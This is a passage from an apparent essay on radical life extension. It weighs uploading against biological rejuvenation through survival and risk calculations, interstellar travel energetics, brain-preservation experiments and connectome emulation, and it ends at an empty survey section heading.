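The greater difficulty might be keeping old memories distinct as new ones accumulate. People already forget most of what happens to them, and a thousand-year-old might remember their first century about as well as adults remember being three. Uploading alone would not fix this, since a faithful upload would forget as the original did. An enhanced upload could have a better memory, at some risk of value drift. A biological human could instead keep detailed records and have an AI search them, which would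 preserve the facts but perhaps not the experience of remembering.

Medicine might also repair or extend the brain itself. Reprogramming can help only cells that are still alive, but Bostrom imagines curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the neurons it has killed. New neurons would lack the connections that stored the old memories, so they could restore the ability to learn more easily than the memories themselves. If doctors replaced cells a few at a time, before the old ones failed, the surrounding circuits might train the new ones. This would be a living-tissue version of the gradual replacement that Chalmers considers the safest way to upload. Implants could add storage that cells cannot provide, although a person who kept adding them would eventually be hard to tell from an upload.

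### Whether a restored backup saves anyone

The long life expectancies in the table count restoring a backup as survival. If the restored upload is only a successor, a person's life ends when the running copy fails. At a 1% yearly risk of failure, that happens after 100 years on average, however many backups exist, which is far less than the 1,400 years expected in a rejuvenated body. The million-year figure would then measure how long somebody like that person continues to exist.

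The same doubt arises about copying a person in the first place. In *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, an essay in a cryonics magazine, Perry argues that science cannot settle whether someone survives as a copy, but that it is rational to accept that they do. This is easier to accept for people who died hoping to be revived, since they have little to lose. A healthy person with 1,400 years ahead of them would risk all of those years by relying on the same answer.

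If somebody invented a detailed scan that left the brain intact, a living person might get some of the benefit without taking that risk. They could stay biological, which destructive scanning doesn't allow, and store the scan in case of a fatal accident. Even someone who doubts that a copy preserves the person would lose nothing by storing a scan.

### The option to wait

A rejuvenated person can always upload later, but destructive scanning is irreversible. A superintelligence might one day build the upload a new biological brain, but if the upload was a different person from the one who was scanned, the person with the new brain would be too.

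Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. In his models, the best wait is longer when people's background risk of death is lower, and the same reasoning applies to uploading. He puts the average person's remaining life today at 40 years. If the risk of death stays constant, that means about a 2.5% chance of dying each year and a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. For a rejuvenated person, the ten-year chance is 0.7%.

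Suppose that uploading has a 10% chance of killing the person, and that research removes a twentieth of the remaining danger each year. Waiting one year then lowers the risk of uploading by half a percentage point. Someone with a 2.5% yearly risk of death would do better to upload at once, since they are more likely to die during the wait than to be saved by it. For the rejuvenated person, the half-point reduction is about seven times the risk of dying that year. If uploaded life is so long that a few decades hardly matter, they should wait nearly 40 years, until the risk of uploading has fallen to about 1.4%.

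Research can make a botched scan less likely, but it may never show whether a perfect scan preserves the person. Someone who waits for that answer could wait forever, so they also have to decide how much risk a longer life is worth.

Bostrom calculates that exchanging 40 expected years for a chance at 1,400 lengthens life on average unless the chance of immediate death exceeds 97%. By the same method, exchanging 1,400 years for a chance at 91,000 does so even at a 98% risk. Haggstrom objects that hardly anyone has such preferences, and that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom ignores consent, but consent matters less for uploading, because people who choose to upload risk only their own lives.

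The answer changes for people who care less about the distant future. Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually in some of his models. At that rate, a life with constant yearly risk *p* is worth 1/(*p* + 0.03) years of life now. The rejuvenated life is worth 32.6 years and the upload's 33.3, so uploading justifies at most about a 2% risk of death. The answer would be the same at age 900, because the yearly risk and the discount rate would not have changed.

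## Physical calculations: must people become digital to take part in space expansion?

A rejuvenated person with 1,400 years to live might want to spend some of them at another star. A living traveller needs air, food and shielding for the whole trip, but a stored brain scan weighs almost nothing.

In his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argued that space settlement could be much easier for "digital people", his term for uploads and similar software minds. They could live anywhere computers can run, and the galaxy has plenty of energy and raw materials for that. He expected digital people to copy themselves and grow their economy until they had to leave the solar system for more energy and materials. Once aligned superintelligence arrives, AI would do the work behind that growth, so the pressure to leave would depend on how large a population people wanted.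 Anyone who wanted to go would still face the physical problem of getting there.

### The energy to move a kilogram

The least energy that can bring a mass *m* up to speed *v* is its kinetic energy:

*E*/*m* = (γ − 1)*c*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At half that speed, γ is 1.155, so each kilogram needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, and a 100-tonne crewed ship would need 1.4 × 10²¹ joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 6 × 10²⁰ joules. At that rate, launching the ship would take as much energy as the world uses in 2.3 years, and launching a one-kilogram data payload would take as much as it uses in 12 minutes.

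The traveller also has to stop. A rocket that brakes at the far end must carry its fuel the whole way, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate the extra mass with the relativistic rocket equation:

launch mass ÷ arrival mass = exp[artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ *u*]

The exhaust speed *u*, as a fraction of the speed of light, is about 0.04 for their fission rocket, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The last column of the table uses the fission figure, and the energy columns exclude braking fuel.

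| Speed | Trip to the nearest star | World energy use to launch 100 tonnes | World energy use to launch 1 kg | Launch mass per kg that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 425 years | 6.6 hours | 0.2 seconds | 1.3 kg |
| 10% | 42 years | 4 weeks | 24 seconds | 12.5 kg |
| 50% | 8.5 years | 2.3 years | 12 minutes | 1 million kg |

To travel at half the speed of light, the 100-tonne ship would have to set out weighing 100 million tonnes with its fuel. At 1% of the speed of light, the fuel would add less than a third to the ship's mass. Travelling more slowly therefore saves far more energy than one might expect, and a long-lived crew has time for the longer trip.

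At any given speed, the crewed ship needs 100,000 times as much energy as the data payload. This is a good reason for our own civilization not to send crews, but a much weaker one for a civilization that can collect most of its star's light. The Sun gives off more energy in two millionths of a second than the world uses in a year. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that moving ten billion biological humans to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10³¹ joules for speeding up and slowing down, or about seven hours of the Sun's output. The estimate assumes 1,000 tonnes of ship per person, ten times the ratio on the International Space Station, but leaves out the mass of the fuel.

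### Armstrong and Sandberg's probes

Armstrong and Sandberg studied how hard it would be to settle every reachable galaxy, as part of an argument about why we see no aliens. Their design begins with a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses local material to build factories and copies of itself. They assume it has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. This figure is a guess based on living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design published in 1980.

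To power the launches, automated machines take Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, which supply the energy to mine the planet and lift material into orbit. Factories there turn it into more solar collectors, which beam power back for more mining. Each round takes five years, but the growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. A swarm of collectors then surrounds the Sun.

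The swarm powers coilguns, long magnetic launchers that fire the probes straight at their target galaxies. The probes coast for most of the journey and brake by rocket. A probe launched at half the speed of light needs a 35-tonne fission rocket to stop its 30-gram replicator. At 80% of light speed, a 15-tonne fusion rocket is enough, and at 99%, an antimatter rocket brings the total mass down to five kilograms. Dust is a serious danger at the highest speed, where a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore plan for 40 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed, and two at the lower speeds.

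The fission version reaches 116 million galaxies and uses half an hour of the swarm's output. The fusion version reaches 762 million and uses six hours of output, the figure in the paper's title. The authors consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. If large dust grains were ten times more common, getting beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would be hard.

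Dismantling Mercury and operating a replicator in another galaxy both require AI or something like it, because nobody could supervise the dismantling by hand and the replicator would wait millions of years for an answer from home. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that programmed cells or modified animal brains might do this work instead of conventional AI. The launch, flight and braking do not require an upload.

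They mention human minds only when discussing storage. They allow 100 terabytes per brain, and calculate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold the population of Britain along with all the world's data. Other work on this subject uses two petabytes per brain, and at that size the gram would hold about three million people. Even at the density experimenters had already reached with DNA, a kilogram could store 35 million. The data would have to survive the trip, however, and Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, list protecting computer hardware from radiation among the neglected problems.

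A kilogram of stored people also can't do anything until the replicator makes computers from asteroid rock to run them. djbinder estimates that each person needs about 20,000 of today's best chips. The payload is light because the destination supplies nearly everything else, and those local supplies would help biological settlers too.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-replicating probe. They reject it as impractical because it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate slowly and have "a whole host of social problems". But their figures imply that the Dyson swarm could send a 500-tonne payload to another galaxy at half the speed of light with about two minutes of its energy output. A 5,000-tonne ship would take about twenty minutes' worth. Time is the greater obstacle for a crew, since at that speed the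 trip to Andromeda, one of the nearest galaxies, would take five million years.

### Sending a person as a signal

Once probes have built a receiver, a digital traveller doesn't need a ship at all. The wiring of one brain comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. At one gigabit per second, transmission takes

1.7 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 197 days

and the signal then travels at the speed of light. Someone going to a star ten light-years away would arrive in full about ten and a half years after the transmission began, and would experience none of it. No rocket has to stop them at the other end.

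The result depends heavily on the data rate. At a megabit per second, sending the same person would take 539 years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 20 years to carry the data ten light-years, so a signal would arrive first only if the link carried more than about 54 megabits per second. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) lists sending data back over such distances among the unsolved engineering challenges. A superintelligence with a star's energy could presumably build very large transmitters and receivers.

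For large groups, a ship is much better than transmission. Sending a million people one after another at a gigabit per second would take more than half a million years, while storage as dense as DNA could hold them all in a few tens of grams. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that a fully computerized civilization could put its people on the same ships as its first probes, so exploration and settlement would be a single mission.

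Anyone who doubts that restoring a backup would save them will also doubt that transmitting a scan would take them anywhere. Someone who accepts copying could travel as data and become biological again on arrival, if a superintelligence could build a living brain from the scan.

### Ways to go while staying biological

The simplest alternative is a slow ship with a very long-lived crew. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) notes that the trip to the nearest star would take about 100,000 years at the speed of the New Horizons spacecraft, but that the Daedalus fusion rocket design could in theory reach 12% of the speed of light. Even at 1% of the speed of light, which would make the trip 425 years long, about three-quarters of the crew would survive if the ship were as safe as life on Earth would be for Bostrom's rejuvenated people.

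*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) considers a voyage of 100 light-years at 1% of light speed, which would take 10,000 years. Fewer than one in a thousand of the original crew would survive it. Half would survive the same voyage at 10% of light speed. The article quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote in 1966 that interstellar travel was "a problem of motivation and not of physics". He may well have been right for nearby stars and patient people.

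Very fast ships could in principle take a crew further, because time slows down on board. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calculates that a civilization using all of its star's output could accelerate tens of thousands of large vessels to a γ of about 10,000. At that speed, a crew could coast to Andromeda in 250 years of their own time. To stop there using Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket, each vessel would have to start with about 40 million times its final mass, and the star could no longer power even one such launch at the same acceleration. The crew would need to brake without carrying fuel, such as with a magnetic sail that pushes against the magnetic field of the galaxy ahead.

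AI probes could also make the journey safer for a crew by going first. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) describes missions in which AI builds colonies in space or on a planet before humans arrive. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), self-replicating probes survey possible destinations and build large space habitats called O'Neill colonies for the people following in slower "worldships".

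Alternatively, the probes could bring no living adults and grow humans when they arrive. *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (Edwards, 2021) proposes sending frozen embryos, which artificial wombs would develop into newborns. *Embryo endgames*, also by Edwards, replaces the adult crew of the most distant missions with androids. Mole's proposal, described on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, would fit the whole colony into a one-kilogram probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. After landing, tiny robots would emerge, build larger robots and greenhouses, and eventually raise humans. A probe like this would weigh no more than the data payload, so the energy argument does not favor uploads over it.

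The settlers' genomes could be sent later by radio. A human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so sending it at a gigabit per second would take six seconds. The machinery to turn that data into a child doesn't exist, and the relevant biology is at an early stage. In 2026, according to Scientific American's *China just launched fake human embryos to its space station*, Chinese researchers sent the station structures made from stem cells that mimic the first days of an embryo but could never become a person. The Chinese Academy of Sciences calls it the first study of its kind in space. Machines would also have to raise the first children, which is hard to accept unless the AI is aligned and very good at it.

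Growing humans at the destination gives a distant planet a biological population, but it doesn't take anyone there who is alive now. That may be enough for people who care about humanity spreading, but not for those who want to go in person.

People could also stay in the solar system for a very long time. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* puts the energy needed to protect Earth, including an artificial sun, at 5.4 × 10³⁴ joules over ten billion years. That is more than 5,000 times the energy needed to move everyone, but it averages only about 9,000 times the world's current rate of energy use. The Sun's output is more than two billion times that average.

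### Settling, owning, deciding and witnessing

Of these, settling has the most alternatives to uploading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats AI-run industry, not biological migration, as the key to expansion. Machines could fill the galaxy this way without any people, which some space enthusiasts object to. One reader quoted in Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* asked how anyone could create a spacefaring civilization "without direct human participation". But the same machines could build homes for biological people wherever somebody wanted them.

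Owning a distant star doesn't require going there. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from 2026, has an epilogue in which people hold claims on galaxies and can sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would end up with most of the universe, and suggests making the shares impossible to sell. Its author expects that nearly everyone could find some use for theirs, if only to "mine it and send the output home to Earth". (*On owning galaxies* doubts that human property rights would survive superintelligence at all, but its argument is mainly about AI with little reason to respect them.)

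The same objection to *AI 2040* assumes that a person with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as a person with one. This is plausible for an upload, which can turn more energy into more computing and so more years of thought. But accidents will kill a biological human long before even one star runs out of fuel, so owning more stars wouldn't lengthen their life. A biological person can own a galaxy as easily as an upload can, but would get much less personal use out of it.

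Light delay makes it harder to make decisions together. A government on Earth would learn of a crime in Andromeda about 2.5 million years after it happened. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would enforce a few universal rules in the new colony and stop the colony from launching unguarded probes. The rules would protect property and forbid both astronomical suffering and anything that might destroy the universe. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes one such danger, self-replicating machines that search the galaxy for life and wipe it out.

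People who stay on Earth could choose these rules before the first launch, without uploading anyone. Forethought would delay expansion to give them time to think, since bad rules might be very hard to change later. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them, but a renewal vote is hard to hold across a galaxy. Forethought's guards could receive updated rules by radio, and local people or AI could handle whatever the rules left open. Someone who wanted their own judgment applied in every colony would have a reason to send an upload, though a behavioural model of them might decide most cases the same way.

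Forethought also gives an example in which one party wants the uploads themselves. Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on something Andy values, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl in Andromeda. A robot colony or a population of newly grown humans would not satisfy Earl. He could not easily check from Earth that Andy was running the copies, but a guard in Andromeda could.

That leaves witnessing, which matters most to people who want to see other worlds for themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) discusses whether human crews will ever fly to the stars now that AI could go instead, and suggests that we may not have to choose between them. A robotic spacecraft near another planet could photograph its volcanoes and oceans, and a superintelligence could turn the data into a landscape for people at home to walk through. But they would be exploring a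 recording. If they asked a spacecraft at the nearest star to turn over a rock, they would wait more than eight years to see what was underneath.

An upload could explore another world first-hand. In the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects digital people to learn to control robot bodies with cameras for eyes. After a few years of exploring, the upload could transmit itself home with its memories. A biological human could take a slow ship to see the nearest stars in person, but the trip would take decades or centuries. To reach Andromeda, a person alive today would have to travel as data unless somebody solves the braking problem, even if they wanted a living body on arrival.

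## Laboratory experiments: preserved brains and emulated animals

Some people have had their brains preserved after death in the hope of being revived. Medicine that stops ageing can't bring them back, so if uploading is the only way to revive some of them, it will keep that purpose even after the living have stopped ageing. Two kinds of laboratory research are relevant to whether this could work. One tests whether a brain's wiring survives preservation, and the other whether a computer model built from an animal's wiring behaves like the animal.

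Fortune (2024) put the number of people frozen worldwide at around 500. Most are with two American nonprofits. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan holds 278 people and Alcor in Arizona more than 200, according to The Decision Magazine's *Death as a service*. Both practise cryonics, cooling the body or head to −196 °C in liquid nitrogen, usually after replacing the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze. Sparks Brain Preservation, an Oregon nonprofit, offers chemical fixation as its standard procedure, at $45,000, and keeps liquid nitrogen for some cases where fixation is impossible (*Services*). Chemically fixed people are the most likely to depend on uploading. There are probably far fewer of them than frozen people, though nobody seems to publish a count.

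### Fixing a brain before cooling it

The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Its inventor, who later founded the preservation company Nectome, described the work in a 2026 account, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Neuroscientists could already fix a brain almost instantly with chemicals called aldehydes, but could not keep it intact for a century. Cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely, but filling it with cryoprotectant damaged it. The inventor, then at 21st Century Medicine, decided to fix the brain first and cool it afterwards.

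In the original procedure, a surgeon connects pumps to the blood vessels of a deeply anaesthetized animal, so that the flow never stops, and washes out the blood. The pumps then deliver glutaraldehyde, which spreads from the capillaries into the tissue and forms chemical bridges between neighbouring proteins, locking them in place. Over the next several hours, the pumps raise the concentration of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, to 65 grams per 100 millilitres of solution. The brain is then stored at −135 °C, where the fluid inside it hardens into a glass without forming ice crystals.

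When cryoprotectant is pumped through a fresh brain, water leaves through the capillary walls faster than the cryoprotectant can enter, and the brain can lose more than half its weight. Fixing the tissue first helps it hold its structure while the cryoprotectant soaks in slowly.

In 2010 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered $100,000 for preserving a large mammal's brain and a smaller award for the brain of an animal such as a rabbit. The connectome, the full pattern of connections between the brain's neurons, had to stay intact enough for someone to trace each synapse back to the neurons it joins. The brain also had to be very likely to last 100 years.

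Hayworth spent three days watching the inventor preserve, vitrify and rewarm a rabbit's brain and a pig's, and he put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged them himself. His microscope repeatedly shaved off a very thin layer with an ion beam and photographed the fresh surface, producing three-dimensional images with a resolution of 8 or 16 nanometres. A synapse is about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and another expert on brain wiring, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through samples from randomly chosen places and agreed that the wiring was intact. The rabbit brain won the smaller prize in 2016, and the pig brain won the larger one in 2018.

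This is strong evidence that the method preserves the wiring of a healthy animal, even though the judges could examine only small samples. Nobody has tested a century of storage. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the rabbit's brain came out of cold storage the day after it went in. A brain is expected to last a century because molecules hardly move in very cold glass. A 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, accepts that reasoning and concludes that no other method has been shown to keep a mammal's connectome in a form that could last so long.

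### From laboratory animals to people

A surgeon can connect the pumps to an animal while its heart is beating, but for a person, the law requires the team to wait until a doctor has declared death. Within roughly 7 to 15 minutes of the heart stopping, the brain's blood vessels change so that fluid pumped in later misses whole regions.

Nectome's founder originally hoped that preservation could start up to two hours after death. Experiments on rats cut that window to 12 minutes, even with a blood thinner given before death. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) gives the limit in Nectome's preprint as about 14 minutes, and reports clear cellular breakdown when the pumping started closer to 18. In a pig, the surgeon connected the pumps four and a half minutes after death, and the brain appears traceable. The preprint, which Future Timeline (2026)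 covered in March, describes a procedure for people who choose physician-assisted death, since almost nobody else dies at a time that a surgical team can plan for.

Nectome also let an outsider test the method. Andrew Critch, cofounder of a grant-maker called the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched the founder preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. One half of the brain stayed overnight at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C. Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and took them to a laboratory at Berkeley for imaging. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved. He then recommended a $550,000 investment in the company. The random choice of slices makes this evidence more convincing than a company's own pictures, though the test used only one rat.

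Results from human brains are much worse.

| Brain | Delay after death | Method | What electron microscopy showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit and pig (prize entries) | None | Fixation, then cooling | Traceable |
| Rat | 5 minutes | Fixation, then cooling | Traceable |
| Pig | About 5 minutes | Fixation, then cooling | Appears traceable |
| Man of 46 with the nerve disease ALS | About 90 minutes | Fixation through the blood vessels | Swelling and blurred tissue, not traceable |
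| Man of 73 with cancer | 3 hours, after two days short of oxygen | Cryoprotectant without fixation | Synapses visible, tissue too shrunken to trace |
| Woman who died by assisted suicide | 20 hours | Soaking in fixative | Synapses visible, tissue full of small holes |

Nectome's founder considers the 46-year-old's brain the best-preserved whole human brain, but some parts of it received no fixative. The woman's case comes from a 2026 report, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*. Her doctors preserved her brain only after an autopsy the next morning, so her case is weak evidence of what a fast procedure could achieve.

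The 73-year-old most resembles the typical person in storage. A 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy's team at 21st Century Medicine describes samples from his brain. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a LessWrong review of the preprint, explains that the samples are hard to judge because severe shrinkage might be hiding broken membranes. Partly reversing the shrinkage returned his cells to their normal shapes, but the researchers checked this only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections survived. In rabbits, partial reversal made the images clearer but still not traceable, and removing too much cryoprotectant too quickly burst some neurons. The team says it has since solved that problem in unpublished work.

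Hoodline reported in May 2026 that Nectome planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. The company has not yet published evidence of a human brain preserved well enough to trace its connections, so a good result from even one volunteer would be a large advance. But such a result would not help people whose preservation began too late. A superintelligence could probably reconstruct much more from damaged tissue than a human expert can, for example by matching the torn ends of nerve fibres, but it could only guess at a connection that the damage had erased.

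Using guesses based on diaries and relatives' stories would make the result partly a behavioural model. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates how such a model differs from an emulation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

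### Repairing a brain or scanning it

To revive a vitrified person biologically, doctors would have to warm the brain without letting ice form, wash out the cryoprotectant, repair every injury and get the cells working again. There is a little evidence that some of this is possible. Future Timeline mentions that researchers revived electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue in 2025. The most detailed plan for reviving a whole person is Robert Freitas's 700-page book *Cryostasis Revival*, which the cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle recommends to people who doubt the science. The plan relies on medical robots small enough to work inside cells, which nobody has built.

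Cooling also tends to crack the brain, because different tissues shrink at different rates. Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026), a news page from an advocacy group, describes a storage unit meant to reduce cracking by keeping whole bodies at about −140 °C instead of −196 °C. The first unit reached a Swiss facility in August 2026 and was still being tested in September. Cracks are a bigger problem for repair than for scanning, because a computer can line up the two sides of a clean break in an image, while a doctor has to rejoin the actual blood vessels and nerve fibres.

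Fixation makes biological revival much harder still. A neuron works because its proteins can move. Its ion channels open and close, and its enzymes change shape as they react. Glutaraldehyde ties these proteins to their neighbours with strong chemical bonds. To revive the cells, somebody would have to break those bonds throughout the brain without breaking the proteins. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, written by someone who has proposed fixation as a way to preserve people, calls fixation "definitively lethal by contemporary medical criteria". A scanner doesn't need the proteins to move, and the bonds hold the cell's parts where they were in life.

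Scanning may not be the only way to revive someone whose brain has been fixed, because a superintelligence might eventually undo the fixation molecule by molecule. It might also scan the brain and use the data to grow a new biological one. The person would then not have to live as software, though the usual doubts about being a copy would remain. Fixed brains are therefore a stronger reason to develop scanning than to develop digital life, although running the scan on a computer looks far easier than rebuilding all of a brain's synapses in living tissue.

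### Emulated worms and flies

Nobody can yet test revival on a mammal, but researchers have built models of much smaller brains. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its first wiring diagram in 1986 and have since made about ten complete maps of individual worms. Models that connect the worm's simulated neurons to a simulated body and surroundings now reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but nobody has yet emulated the complete worm. The best recordings of a living worm cover only about half its neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* rated models of several species on ten measures, and no model scored highly on all of them.

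The fruit fly is a harder case, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Researchers have mapped its full connectome, using AI to trace the neurons and correcting the tracing by hand. Models of the whole adult brain built from that map have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. For example, a researcher can switch on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, see which others become active, and look for the same response in real flies.

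That is encouraging for people in storage, since the best preservation keeps the brain's wiring. But predicting what a feeding circuit does falls far short of reproducing a fly. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave when an animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. They also often run without a body.

Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. AI has driven much of the fall, and a superintelligence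 could presumably reduce the cost much further.

The usual plan for emulating an animal is to record its brain activity while it is alive, then kill it and map its wiring, so that researchers can adjust the model until it matches the recordings. This plan won't work for the people now in storage, because nobody recorded their individual neurons and nobody can do so now. Reviving them would depend on working out how each neuron behaved from its shape, its connections and whatever molecules remain, which the report calls an unsolved challenge. Its strategy is to learn how structure relates to behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply that knowledge to larger brains. Experiments on flies and fish could therefore help to revive people who died decades earlier.

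### Why a model with fixed connections cannot learn

Many current models also give every synapse a permanent strength. In a simple model, the input to neuron *i* is the sum of the signals from all the neurons connected to it, each multiplied by the strength of the connection:

input to *i* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*

Here *sⱼ* is the signal from neuron *j*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of its synapse onto neuron *i*. Suppose a smell makes one neuron send 10 spikes through a synapse of strength 0.2 to a neuron that makes the animal retreat. The input is 2, and the retreat neuron needs 5 to fire, so the animal stays put. If the animal then gets an electric shock each time it encounters the smell, a real brain might strengthen the synapse to 0.6. The same smell would now produce an input of 6, and the animal would retreat. In a model with fixed synapse strengths, the input would stay at 2 however many shocks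 the animal received.

Such a model can hold something in mind for a while because activity keeps circulating among its neurons, much as a person repeats a phone number until they have dialled it. When that activity stops, the memory is lost. Someone revived this way might remember their wedding but would soon forget anything new, including having been revived.

To fix this, researchers need to know how each kind of synapse changes with experience. They have to learn these rules from living tissue, because a preserved brain shows the state of its synapses at death but doesn't directly show how they would have changed afterward. The online summary doesn't list learning among its requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", so a laboratory could emulate a human brain to that standard and still be unable to let the person resume their life.

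### Memories and the person who had them

None of these experiments has read a memory from a preserved brain. There are good reasons to think long-term memories are stored in physical structure. Deep anaesthesia and severe cooling can silence the brain's electrical activity, and patients still wake up as themselves. Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* also refers to studies in which worms kept a memory after vitrification and thawing. But those worms were revived and showed the memory through their behaviour, so nobody had to find it in an image of a dead brain.

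A convincing test would be to train some animals to fear one sound and others to fear another, preserve their brains, and ask researchers to work out from scans alone which sound each animal had learned to fear. People working on the problem expect to decode a memory from a preserved brain within about five years. Success would show that the information survives preservation and that researchers can read at least some of it, although a single learned fear is far simpler than a person's memory of their childhood.

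Even a perfect test of this kind would not show whether the revived mind was the same person, though people in storage have little to lose if it isn't.

### Preservation as a reason not to rush AI

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argued in 2026 that preservation could make the arrival of superintelligence safer. About 170,000 people die every day, and some people want to build powerful AI quickly so that it can cure the dying. If the dying had a plausible way to wait for future medicine, they would lose much less from a ten-year delay, and society could spend those years making AI safer. In Bostrom's models, too, people should wait longer when their risk of dying during the wait is lower.

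The reasoning is sound for someone who trusts preservation, but few people do. In 2024, after more than half a century of cryonics, the number of people in frozen storage was about the number who die worldwide every four minutes. The best method also requires a death planned to the minute, so it is unavailable to people who die suddenly or who live where assisted dying is illegal. Surveyed doctors typically gave a one-in-four chance of revival, and at those odds a dying person would still have much to gain from a cure that arrived in time.

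It is also unclear whether fear of death drives the AI race. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks money and power are more likely motives for the people running AI companies, most of whom have decades left to live. But he argues that "people are dying" is still a persuasive argument against slowing down, and that preservation would weaken it. That may be true, but a company with a strong commercial reason to hurry can find other arguments. The Cryonics Society, which is sympathetic, calls his essay "speculative commentary". Preservation might modestly reduce public pressure for speed if it became cheap, common and well tested, and it is worth researching for the people who want it anyway.

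If people accept a slower path to superintelligence because they were promised that preservation would let them wait for it, the people alive when it arrives owe them a serious attempt at revival.

### What the preserved agreed to

Some people in storage may have wanted doctors to repair their bodies and never considered being scanned, while others may have considered it and refused. An aligned superintelligence is supposed to act on people's wishes, but it can't ask someone in a glass-like state at −196 °C. Scanning would also probably destroy a brain that might otherwise have been repaired later.

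A signed refusal should count for a lot. Doctors treat an unconscious stranger because they assume the stranger wants to live, but they generally respect a competent adult's written refusal of treatment, even when the patient will die without it. By the same reasoning, someone who accepted only biological revival should stay in storage for as long as possible. Waiting does them little harm, since a vitrified brain hardly changes over a century if somebody keeps it cold. If biological revival proved impossible for them, following their instructions would mean leaving them dead.

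A preserved person who left no view on uploading has not refused it. The first cryonics patient went into storage in 1967, when few people could have had an informed opinion about uploading. A superintelligence might predict such a person's answer by reading what they wrote and building a model of their behaviour. The model could be wrong, and it would be least reliable about a choice the person never faced. It seems right to try the reversible options first, and to let anyone revived as an upload decide whether to remain one.

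People who choose fixation can prevent much of this trouble by stating whether they would accept life as an upload, a new biological body, or either. Their paperwork may not record that choice. Hoodline reports that Nectome's Oregon volunteers would have to donate their bodies and brains for research, and a research donation ordinarily entitles the donor to nothing in return. Whoever has custody of those brains in a hundred years could scan them to study how memory works without ever running the resulting emulations. A volunteer who hopes to wake up would need a separate agreement with an institution likely to outlast the company.

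## Surveys: what experts and the public think of uploading and revival

Nobody can yet measure the chances that a person whose brain is preserved will be revived, so researchers have asked neuroscientists and doctors to estimate them.

### Neuroscientists on preserved memories

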